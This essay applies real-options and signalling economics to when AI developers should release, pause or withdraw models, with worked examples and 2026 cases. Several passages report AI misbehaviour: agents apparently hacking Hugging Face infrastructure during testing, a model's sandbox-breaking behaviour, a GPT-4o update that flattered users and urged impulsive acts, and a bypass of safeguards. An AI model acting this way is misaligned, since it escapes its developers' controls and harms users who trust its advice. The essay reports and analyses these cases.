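# When to release an AI model: real-options and signalling models of timing, pauses and safety disclosure

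## What is decided when an AI model is released

A developer releases an AI model by making all or part of it available to people outside its own organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, similarly defines release as making a model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. After training, someone has to choose who gets the model, in what form and on what date. That choice usually comes before anyone knows everything the model can do, and some consequences of the choice are permanent.

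Economists have two kinds of model for choices like this. Real-options models calculate the value of being able to delay an irreversible decision. Signalling models describe what outsiders infer from a decision when the decision-maker knows more than they do. Both were developed decades before the AI industry existed, to answer questions about forests and job applicants respectively.

### Forms of access

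Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, describes six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), ordered from least to most open: fully closed, staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service, downloadable access and fully open. A developer deciding when to release a finished model has five main choices.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | What the developer can take back |
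|---|---|---|---|
| Continued testing | Staff and invited testers | Every test | Everything, unless a test affects outside systems |
| Internal use only | Staff | All use that it logs | Access, though not the work staff have already done with the model |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer has vetted | Use that passes through its own servers | Any partner's access, though not what the partner has learned |
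| Hosted service | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers | Access for everyone, though not answers already given |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Very little after the download | Almost nothing |

Testing can go on well after a model looks finished. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model named Astra but said it would still release it eventually, according to Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A few outsiders often help test a model before release. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation METR tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

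A company can use a model without releasing it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, for longer tasks that the model carries out on its own and for generating data. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had no plan to release it. Internal use therefore brings part of the benefit of a model, and part of the risk, without a release. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face during testing. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anyone who estimates the value of waiting should not assume that an unreleased model carries no risk.

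With partner access and hosted services, the weights can stay on machines that the developer controls, an arrangement Toby Shevlane calls structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as a controlled interface that lets the developer enforce its rules of use, monitor what users do and revoke their access. A developer can also make separate release decisions for different abilities of the same model, offering some to everyone and others only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security reports that when Fable blocks a risky request, an older Anthropic model answers instead.

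A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw it after release. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on the predecessors of these two models after researchers found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic suspended both for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to the Austrian outlet news.at in *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*.

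Nobody could have done that with published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey from 2026, explains that such models spread quickly and irreversibly, and that users can retrain them to remove safeguards. Users have already done so with thousands of text models. Once the weights are published, the developer also cannot centrally monitor how the model is used.

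*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which determines whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and how useful the system is in practice. For example, most people cannot use publicly released weights that need a data centre to run.

A developer can move down the table over time. It can test a model this month, host it next month and publish the weights a year later. Moving back up is easy from a partner programme, awkward from a popular service and practically impossible once the weights are public. The date of each step matters so much because later steps are harder to reverse.

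### One decision seen in two ways

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at writing software. Tests have not yet shown whether the model would also seriously help people break into computer systems, and a few more months of testing would settle the question. Customers would pay for the model today.

In a real-options model, a single developer faces this uncertainty alone. The model starts from expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It then applies discounting, which treats money that arrives later as worth less than the same sum now, so each month of delay slightly reduces the value of future earnings. Finally, it includes irreversible cost, the part of a loss that the developer cannot recover by changing course later. For example, if attackers use the AI model to rob a hospital, withdrawing it the next day does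 not undo the robbery.

A developer can wait, read the test results and release a model only if they are good. Waiting delays some income and so reduces its present value, but it avoids the irreversible loss in the cases where the results are bad. The simple rule of releasing as soon as the expected value is above zero ignores this possibility because it treats the choice as now or never. Economists call the opportunity to act now or later a real option because it resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later. The two features that matter are that the spending is largely irreversible and that the firm can put it off while it learns more. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, found both in most business investment. A threshold formula can specify exactly how good the prospects must be before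 acting is better than waiting.

Waiting has this value only if new information arrives during the wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing where further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A developer that postpones a release and runs no new tests may just be losing money, unless it learns something from elsewhere.

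Once the tests are over, the developer knows the answer, but its customers, investors, rivals and the government do not. The developer then has private information, and the others have to go by what they can see, which is the release date or a delay, and possibly a system card. A system card describes a model's abilities, the tests the developer has run and the safeguards it has added. Developers publish system cards partly by choice and partly because rules now require some disclosure.

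The gain from each release date now depends on how outsiders interpret it. Waiting becomes more attractive if they take a delay as a sign of care, and less attractive if they take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. To interpret a delay sensibly, outsiders need some idea of which developers would delay. In an equilibrium, each party does the best it can given what the others do, and outsiders' beliefs match what developers of each type actually do. In a separating equilibrium, developers with safe models act differently from those with dangerous ones, so outsiders can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, and outsiders learn nothing from the date about which type a developer is.

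The Astra delay can be interpreted in more than one way. OpenAI said it delayed the release because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) interpreted his remark as a hint of misalignment, meaning that the model was pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Hacking abilities and misalignment are different problems, and a customer or a regulator would respond to them differently.

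OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and they had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while persuading governments that their models were not too dangerous (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*). Delaying a release could well worry investors even if it reassured governments.

### Forests and the value of waiting

The idea that irreversibility gives waiting a value of its own goes back to two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities that damage the environment at an uncertain cost. They showed that in certain important cases the uncertainty itself lowers the net benefit of going ahead, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered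 a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff.

The reason is easiest to see in a two-period model, such as the one in *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013). In the first period a planner either preserves a forest or builds on it, and building is final. Before the second period the planner learns what the forest is worth. A planner who anticipates learning finds the best second-period action for each thing he or she might learn, then averages the results. A planner who ignores learning takes the average first and picks a single action to suit it. The first planner's result can never be worse, since he or she could still choose the same action in every case. The difference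 between the two results is the value of learning, which is lost if the planner builds in the first period. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value.

Acting at once can still be the better choice, because, as Traeger states, the value of learning may be positive but too small to outweigh the benefit of acting immediately. The original results also cover only choices that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits rise in proportion to their scale. Publishing a model's weights is close to all-or-nothing, but a hosted service that grows one customer at a time fits these conditions less well.

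Arrow and Fisher were concerned with efficient policy, which has to count the harm to everyone. A company may count only the harm it expects to pay for through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so the best wait for the company can be shorter than the best wait for society.

### Job applicants and the meaning of a costly act

The theory of signals began with *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines what an employer can learn about applicants whose productivity it cannot observe before hiring them. Spence called the visible attributes that applicants cannot change indices. He called those they can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education, signals. In these terms, the country in which an AI developer was founded is an index, and the months it spends on testing are a signal.

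In Spence's numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer believes that anybody with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, is worth 2 and that everybody else is worth 1, and sets wages to match. Education then raises a worker's wage only if it reaches *y\**, and any beyond that adds nothing, so every worker chooses either zero or exactly *y\**.

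A less productive worker does better with no education than with *y\** if 1 is greater than 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. A more productive worker does better with *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 is greater than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers choose it, and the people the employer hires confirm its belief. Spence called such beliefs self-confirming, and they make the outcome an equilibrium.

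Education in this example does not make anyone more productive. It is informative only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If the costs were equal, both groups would respond to the same wages in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from their education. This is the condition to check whenever somebody claims that a delay proves a developer's caution, and it may well not hold. For example, a developer whose model is behind schedule anyway gives up very little by announcing a delay for safety.

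Any value of *y\** between 1 and 2 can separate the two groups, so the theory does not determine how much education employers will expect or, in the case of AI releases, how long a delay outsiders will expect. Signalling can also be wasteful. Without it, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is 2 − *q* if *q* is the share of less productive workers. Those workers always lose when signalling begins, because their wage falls to 1. The more productive workers also lose if *y\**/2 is greater than *q*. If *y\** is 1.5, for example, they are worse off whenever the less productive group makes up less than three quarters of the population. Careful developers could similarly wait longer than their tests require, only because outsiders expect it.

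Spence's signalling model extends easily from workers to companies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), when it awarded Spence a share of the economics prize, mentioned that firms may use dividends to signal their profitability to the stock market. However, Spence assumed that signallers are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, which fits AI badly. The leading AI developers are few, and they release often. Anthropic, for example, released at least three versions of Fable in 2026. Observers can compare one release with the last, and they may trust a developer less if it has misled them before.

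### The literature on AI release dates

Few economic models specifically address when to release an AI model, and most of them date from late 2025 and 2026. Buhai (2025) combines the real-options and signalling approaches in *Real Option AI*. The firm knows more than the public about the state of its technology, chooses between cheap, reversible updates and costly ones that are harder to reverse, and controls how often it publishes news about its performance and safety. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a laboratory that commits to a release schedule in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Attackers and defenders of computer systems then compete using the access the schedule gives them. They observe that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind govern whether to deploy a model but do not model the timing.

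Other recent work studies decisions related to release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), for example, studies when a business should pay the unrecoverable cost of adopting AI while the technology keeps improving. It leaves out competition between firms to isolate timing and learning, but a developer with rivals cannot ignore competition.

These works are theoretical. Buhai derives predictions that someone could test on release notes and published evaluations, and Landolt and colleagues calibrate their game with data on software vulnerabilities and estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models. Such a calibration shows what the model implies for plausible numbers, but it doesn't show that laboratories behave as the model assumes.

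The best way to set or judge a release date is to start with the simplest case, a developer with no rivals and no audience, and estimate what waiting is worth to it. That value depends on what the developer can undo later and on whether the missing information comes from testing or only from use, so both need checking before anyone relies on the estimate. The next step is to consider rivals, since a competitor's release can destroy much of the value of waiting, and then the outsiders who draw conclusions from an early or late date. This analysis should come before decisions about whether to announce a pause, how to widen access in stages, and what safety information to publish and when. The last step is to compare the theory with what developers have actually done.

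## Working out what waiting is worth to a single developer

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) stated that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. A small example with invented numbers shows how a developer with no rivals and no audience can calculate both quantities.

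### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and believes it is safe with probability 0.8. If the model is safe, releasing it is worth 100, counting all future earnings in today's money. If it is harmful, releasing it loses 150, and withdrawing it afterwards recovers none of that. A model that is never released is worth nothing.

Releasing today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50 on average, so a developer who had to release now or never would release now.

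The developer could also spend three months testing the model before release. Revenue would then arrive later and the model would age, so we assume that the delay reduces the value of the release by 10%, gains and losses alike. A perfect test always distinguishes a safe model from a harmful one. The developer releases the model in the 80% of cases where it is safe and shelves it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, so the option to wait adds 22 to the value of releasing immediately.

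Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test catches 70% of harmful models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The safe models that pass add 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, and the harmful ones that pass subtract 0.2 × 0.3 × 150 = 9. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × (72 − 9) = 56.7, only 6.7 more than releasing today, so the test's errors have removed about 70% of the value of the option to wait.

| Choice | Expected value | Gain over releasing today |
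|---|---|---|
| Release today | 50 | 0 |
| Wait a quarter for the perfect test | 72 | 22 |
| Wait a quarter for the imperfect test | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| Wait a quarter and learn nothing | 45 | −5 |

With the perfect test, the developer expects 80 before accounting for delay, so waiting is better as long as the delay removes less than 37.5% of that value, leaving more than 50. With the imperfect test, the developer expects 63, so the limit is about 21%. If delay reduces the value by 10% a quarter, the developer should wait up to four quarters for the perfect test but no more than two for the imperfect one.

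The option to wait for a test also raises how confident the developer should be before releasing immediately. If it had to release now or never, it should release when the probability that the model is safe exceeds 60%. If a perfect test is a quarter away, that threshold rises to about 94%, and if the imperfect test is a quarter away, it rises to about 85%. A developer that ignores the option to wait will release too early whenever its confidence is between 60% and the threshold for the available test.

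Pindyck works through a similar case in which the information comes from the market. A factory costs 800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to 150 or 50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today has an expected profit of 300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth 386. Pindyck counts the lost option to wait as a cost of building today. Added to the 800 for construction, it brings the total cost to 1,186, which is more than the factory's value of 1,100. Similarly, a developer who releases today in the running example gains 50 but gives up an option worth 72.

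### Why only bad news counts

Waiting gains the developer 22 because it avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 150 = 30 but reduces the expected earnings of 80 by 10%, which costs 8. The value of success therefore affects the gain only through this cost. The gain would fall to 14 if success were worth 200 instead of 100, and rise to 52 if the harm were 300 instead of 150.

Waiting for news helps a developer only if the news might be bad enough to make it regret releasing today. If the news is good, a developer that has already released collects the reward anyway. Economists call this the bad news principle, which Maoz (2005), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, traces to a later version of Bernanke's paper. Maoz also shows that changes in a project's prospects can leave the best time to invest unchanged if they affect only sufficiently high profits. The chance that the market is twice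 as large as expected is therefore a poor reason to delay a release.

The principle can also be used to quantify the gap between a company's interest and everyone else's. In the example, the gain from waiting for the perfect test is 0.2 times the loss, minus 8, which is zero when the loss is 40. A developer that expects to bear less than 40 of the 150 itself does better to release at once, even though it should wait if the whole loss is counted.

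For waiting to be worthwhile, bad news also has to arrive before the developer decides, and it has to change the decision. Some harms, such as a slow effect on how people learn to write, would not show up in a quarter of testing, or even a year. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, the release is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 afterwards, a loss of 5.

A test can carry information and still be worthless if no result would change the developer's decision. Suppose it catches only 30% of harmful models and wrongly fails 20% of safe ones. Among models that fail, the safe ones would add 16 to the expected payoff and the harmful ones would subtract 9, so the developer should release the model even after a failed test, and the quarter spent waiting is wasted. If the test wrongly fails 10% of safe models, as before, it has to catch at least 45% of harmful ones to make a quarter's wait worthwhile. Anyone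 who proposes a delay for testing should be able to name a result that would stop the release.

### A value that keeps changing

In the example, the developer learns everything at once, at the end of the quarter. But much of the information that matters to a release arrives gradually, as demand, prices and laws change, and the developer could release on any day. McDonald and Siegel solved this version of the problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and their solution became the standard one after they published the paper in 1986. Dixit and Pindyck later made it a centrepiece of their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

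A firm can pay a fixed, irreversible cost *I* at any time and receive a project worth *V*. It knows what *V* is today, but *V* changes unpredictably:

d*V* = α*V* d*t* + σ*V* d*z*

Here α is the drift, the average growth rate of the project's value. The volatility σ sets the size of the random movements, and d*z* is a random shock that averages zero. With a volatility of 20%, the value after a year is typically about 20% above or below where the drift alone would have put it. The task is to find the trigger *V\**, the level of *V* at which acting becomes better than waiting.

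Let *F*(*V*) be the value of the option to invest. The option pays nothing while the firm holds it, so its expected growth has to provide the whole return that the firm requires, at a discount rate ρ. A rule of calculus for random processes, Itô's lemma, turns that condition into an equation:

½σ²*V*²*F*″ + α*VF*′ − ρ*F* = 0

The first term reflects the firm's freedom not to invest, which means the option gains more from a rise in *V* than it loses from an equal fall. Volatility in *V* therefore raises the option's average value. The solution has the form *F* = *AV*ᵇ, where *A* is a constant and *b* is the positive root of ½σ²*b*(*b* − 1) + α*b* − ρ = 0. This root is greater than 1 as long as the drift α is below the discount rate ρ.

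Two conditions at the trigger settle the remaining unknowns, *A* and *V\**.

- **Value matching:** *F*(*V\**) = *V\** − *I*. At the moment of investing, the firm exchanges the option for the project minus its cost, so the two must be worth the same. If the option were worth more, the firm would keep waiting.
- **Smooth pasting:** *F*′(*V\**) = 1. The net payoff *V* − *I* rises one for one with *V*, and the option's value has to rise at the same rate where the two meet. If the two curves met at an angle, the firm could do better by choosing a slightly different trigger.

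Maoz explains smooth pasting in economic terms. A higher trigger delays investment, which lowers the present value of both the earnings and the cost. At the best trigger, a small further delay loses as much on the earnings as it saves on the cost.

With *F* = *AV*ᵇ, smooth pasting gives *AV\**ᵇ = *V\**/*b*. Value matching gives *AV\**ᵇ = *V\** − *I*. Setting the two equal and solving for *V\** yields the trigger:

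*V\** = *b*/(*b* − 1) × *I*

Since *b* is greater than 1, the trigger is always above the cost. With zero drift, a discount rate of 10% and volatility of 20%, *b* is about 2.79 and the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.56 times its irreversible cost. At 40% volatility, *b* is about 1.72 and the trigger is 2.38 times the cost. Pindyck regards volatilities of 20% to 30% as conservative for many projects, so these values are not extreme. McDonald and Siegel obtain the same two multiples with an interest rate of 5% and correspondingly lower volatilities, because at zero drift the multiple depends only on the ratio of the interest rate to the variance (σ²). Their best-known result is that the trigger is exactly twice the cost when the interest rate equals the variance.

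Zero drift is a generous assumption for an AI model, which loses value as newer ones appear. The drift matters a great deal, as these triggers show, all calculated from the same formula at a 10% discount rate:

| Expected change in value per year | Trigger at 20% volatility | Trigger at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 × cost | 2.38 × cost |
| −5% | 1.28 × cost | 1.84 × cost |
| −25% | 1.08 × cost | 1.29 × cost |
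| −32% | 1.06 × cost | 1.24 × cost |

The last row roughly matches the running example, where delay costs 10% a quarter. Anyone who applies the rule "wait until benefits are twice the costs" to an AI release is assuming that the model keeps its value while the developer waits.

A firm that follows the rule may also never invest. At zero drift, a project that is worth exactly its cost today has a 64% chance of ever reaching the lower trigger in the first row and a 42% chance of reaching the higher one. Investing today would earn nothing, but the option is still worth about 16% and 31% of the cost respectively, according to McDonald and Siegel's figures.

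Volatility in this model measures how fast news changes the project's value, not how unsure the firm is. A developer may have no idea whether its AI model is dangerous, but if it learns nothing from one month to the next, its estimate of the AI model's value doesn't change and the volatility is zero. With zero volatility and no growth, the trigger equals the cost of investing, so the firm should invest as soon as the project breaks even.

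*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, a study of US manufacturers, found that they invest less when uncertainty is higher, which is consistent with theories of irreversible investment. This is some evidence for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't support any particular trigger for a company that sells access to an AI model.

### Fitting the formula to an AI developer

For a developer, *V* could be the present value of what it expects to earn from a released model. *I* would be the spending and losses it cannot recover after the release, such as compensation for harm, damage to its reputation and computing contracts signed to serve customers. *I* excludes the cost of training the model, because the developer has already spent that money.

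The continuous-time model fits AI release only loosely, as the running example shows. Expected earnings there are 80 and the expected irreversible loss is 30, a ratio of 2.67. That is above every trigger in the table, so the formula implies that the developer should release at once, yet waiting for the perfect test adds 22. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that every release incurs *I*, whether early or late. In the example, the harm depends on a hidden fact about the model, and a good test lets the developer avoid the harm altogether. The continuous-time model suits uncertainty about demand, which never ends, while the simple example suits uncertainty about safety, which a test can settle.

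The irreversible cost may also change while the developer waits. McDonald and Siegel allow for this, and the firm should then act when the ratio of value to cost reaches a trigger. The trigger is lower when the two tend to rise and fall together. Suppose value and cost both have zero drift and 40% volatility, and the discount rate is 10%. The trigger is about 3.3 if they move independently and about 1.9 if their correlation is 0.75. The higher correlation seems plausible for an ability such as finding software flaws, which makes a model both more useful and more dangerous. The developer then has less to learn by waiting about whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

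Choosing the discount rate is also difficult. In the basic theory, a firm can infer the right rate from the prices of traded assets that rise and fall with the value of its project. Pindyck warns that no such assets may exist for a new product unrelated to any existing one, and that theory then gives the correct rate only under restrictive assumptions about investors' or managers' attitudes to risk. For a new kind of AI model, a developer would have to choose a rate by judgement and check whether a different rate would change its decision.

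Finally, the option in the formula never expires. McDonald and Siegel note that a new product may suddenly become worthless, for example when a competitor launches a better one, and they show that this risk works like a higher discount rate and lowers the trigger.

### Breakthroughs and backlashes

News about AI often comes in jumps, such as when a laboratory finds a method that makes its models far better, or an accident turns the public and the government against AI. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, built a real-options model around such jumps. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, to refer to a possible super-intelligence. Their examples of jumps include the British government's Lighthill Report of 1973, after which investment in AI collapsed, and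 the advances in deep learning around 2006 that revived it.

In their model, a firm pays a constant research cost while the profit it could earn by entering the market jumps up or down at random times. After entry, its profit still jumps, but the jumps differ in frequency and size. The firm enters when the potential profit reaches a trigger, which again contains the factor *b*/(*b* − 1). The potential profit can jump past the trigger, so a firm that was right to wait can be late to enter within a single day.

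Gries and Naudé find that, in general, more frequent or larger jumps could make the firm wait longer or enter sooner. The firm enters sooner if the breakthroughs outweigh the backlashes by enough and some further conditions hold. They observe that the firm may then enter with an imperfect and perhaps unsafe prototype.

They conclude that developing AGI will be too slow and expensive for most private firms, and that governments or a few very large companies are most likely to build it. This conclusion is a judgement rather than a calculation, because they do not estimate the research cost or the frequency of jumps. The trigger also rises with the firm's total past spending on research. This seems to conflict with the usual real-options reasoning, in which a firm should ignore money it cannot recover whatever it decides.

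The model is only partly useful for a release decision because it describes how long to fund research into general AI before entering the market. It gives an entry date, but the firm has no finished AI system to test for safety and cannot withdraw one after entry. Its main lesson for release is that a developer who expects sudden news should not assume that more uncertainty always favours delay.

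### Earning from an unreleased model

The analysis so far assumes that an unreleased model earns nothing, but by 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption at the largest developers. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Sottiaux added that higher productivity had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. An executive has good reason to praise a product the company has just launched, but saying that it was an advantage before launch also concedes that the company lost little by waiting.

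OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024.

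These numbers show that AI is valuable inside the company, but they don't measure how much of that value depends on a model the public cannot use. List prices also overstate what this use costs OpenAI. Some of the rise in success may come from researchers giving the AI different tasks.

Delay can also be cheap because computers are easy to reassign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra in August because of its possible hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power used for experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. The figures cover training and experiments, so they don't measure lost sales, but they show that holding back a model need not leave expensive hardware idle.

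In the running example, if internal use offsets half the cost of delay, waiting a quarter costs 5% instead of 10%. Waiting for the perfect test is then worth 76 instead of 72, and waiting for the imperfect test is worth 59.9 instead of 56.7.

The effect on the continuous-time trigger is larger, because the firm can go on using the model internally for as long as it likes. Let *k* be the share of the model's full value that the developer could earn without ever releasing it. A release then adds only (1 − *k*)*V*, and this added value has to reach the old trigger. The new trigger is

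*V\** = *b*/(*b* − 1) × *I*/(1 − *k*)

If internal use delivers half of the full value, the trigger doubles. At zero drift, it rises from 1.56 to 3.12 times the irreversible cost at 20% volatility, and from 2.38 to 4.76 times at 40%. As *k* approaches 1, the trigger rises without limit. Pindyck describes the same extreme for investment in general, where a firm that loses nothing by delaying never invests, however valuable the project.

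Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some of their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some think training should stop. The employees' reason is safety, so the debate is not evidence that the companies hold models back for profit. But income from internal use makes it easier for a company to hold a model back indefinitely, whatever its reason.

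The risks of internal use reduce the value of waiting. Suppose a harmful model has a one-in-ten chance of causing the full loss of 150 during a quarter of internal use. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 150 = 3, which lowers the value of waiting for the perfect test from 76 to 73. If the chance is one in five, the value falls to 70, and the developer would do better to stop using the model internally while it runs the test.

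Internal use may also change how quickly a finished model loses its value. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, which is progress at twice the earlier pace. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on an investigation by METR, that Anthropic has already crossed it. Faster research makes an unreleased model more useful to the company, which favours holding it back, but it also brings the next model closer, leaving less time to sell the current one before customers want its successor.

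## Checking what can be undone and where the information comes from

The worked example assumed that withdrawing a harmful model recovers nothing. Suppose instead that the developer can withdraw it soon enough to lose 30 rather than 150. Releasing today is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than the 72 from waiting a quarter for the perfect test. If the loss would be below the break-even point of 40, the developer should release today and rely on withdrawal.

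The imperfect test, which catches 70% of harmful models and fails 10% of safe ones, is useful only at a larger loss. With a loss of 30, releasing models that fail the test would add 8 to the expected payoff from the safe ones and subtract only 4.2 from the harmful ones, so the developer would release even after a failed test. A failed test should stop the release only if the loss is above 57, and the test is worth a quarter's wait only if the loss is above about 104.

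### Measuring reversibility

A developer can't look up the loss from a harmful release, but it can estimate the parts. Harm builds up until somebody notices it and the developer stops it, and some damage remains afterwards:

loss = harm per week × (weeks to detect + weeks to withdraw) + lasting damage

Suppose a harmful model causes damage of 5 a week, the developer needs three weeks to notice and one to withdraw it, and the lasting damage is 10. The total loss is then 30. If noticing takes six weeks, the total loss is 45, and waiting for the perfect test is better again.

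Copies that the developer can't recall raise the average loss quickly. If they account for a share *s* of the use and their harm continues up to the full 150, the average loss is 30 + 120*s*, which reaches 40 when *s* is one twelfth. The same formula applies if *s* is instead the probability that withdrawal fails altogether, so a developer who plans to release and withdraw if necessary has to be about 92% sure that withdrawal will work.

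| What to check | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect harm | The developer can search its logs and read complaints | The developer depends on reports from outside |
| Time to withdraw | Hours or days, if an older version can take over | The developer can only stop further downloads from its own site |
| Copies beyond recall | None, unless someone steals the weights | Every download |
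| Users who depend on the model | All of them lose it at once | They can keep running it |
| Knowledge that has spread | Stays with users | Stays with users |

Downloadable weights do better on one row, because nobody can take the model away from a hospital or company that depends on it.

### Two withdrawals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about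 24 hours.

Detection therefore took about three days and complete withdrawal about two more. Both were quick for reasons that won't hold for every harm. ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and any of them could notice the fault in ordinary conversations and complain, but somebody who uses a model to break into computers will try to hide it. Withdrawal was quick because OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. OpenAI did not estimate how many people had acted on the model's advice, so the lasting damage is unknown.

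In the second withdrawal, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. The order came within days of Fable's public release and gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

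A developer can thus shut down a hosted model almost at once, but it can withdraw the model from one group of users only if it already knows who they are. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that the government let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again in late June. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

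We can learn little from the episode about how fast anyone detects harm, because observers disagree about what prompted the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to Amazon's report of a way around the safeguards and calls the decision arbitrary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* also mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, as well as Anthropic's long dispute with the administration.

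It does show that someone other than the developer may decide to withdraw a model. Transformer describes the uncertainty and disruption this caused for customers, and the Center for American Progress sees an emerging system of licensing that is voluntary in name only. A developer should therefore count the risk that a government suspends even a safe model. Suppose a safe model has a one in ten chance of being suspended, which would reduce its value from 100 to 75. Releasing today is then worth 74 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 25 = 72, the same as waiting for the perfect test, if a tested model would not be suspended.

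### Releasing first and fixing later

Developers can correct some faults without withdrawing a model. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that can release a product with bugs and patch it afterwards. Writing a patch costs roughly the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so the company has an incentive to release earlier, with more bugs, and fix them once the market is larger. A manufacturer of physical goods has to repair each item, so market size doesn't affect its choice of quality in this way.

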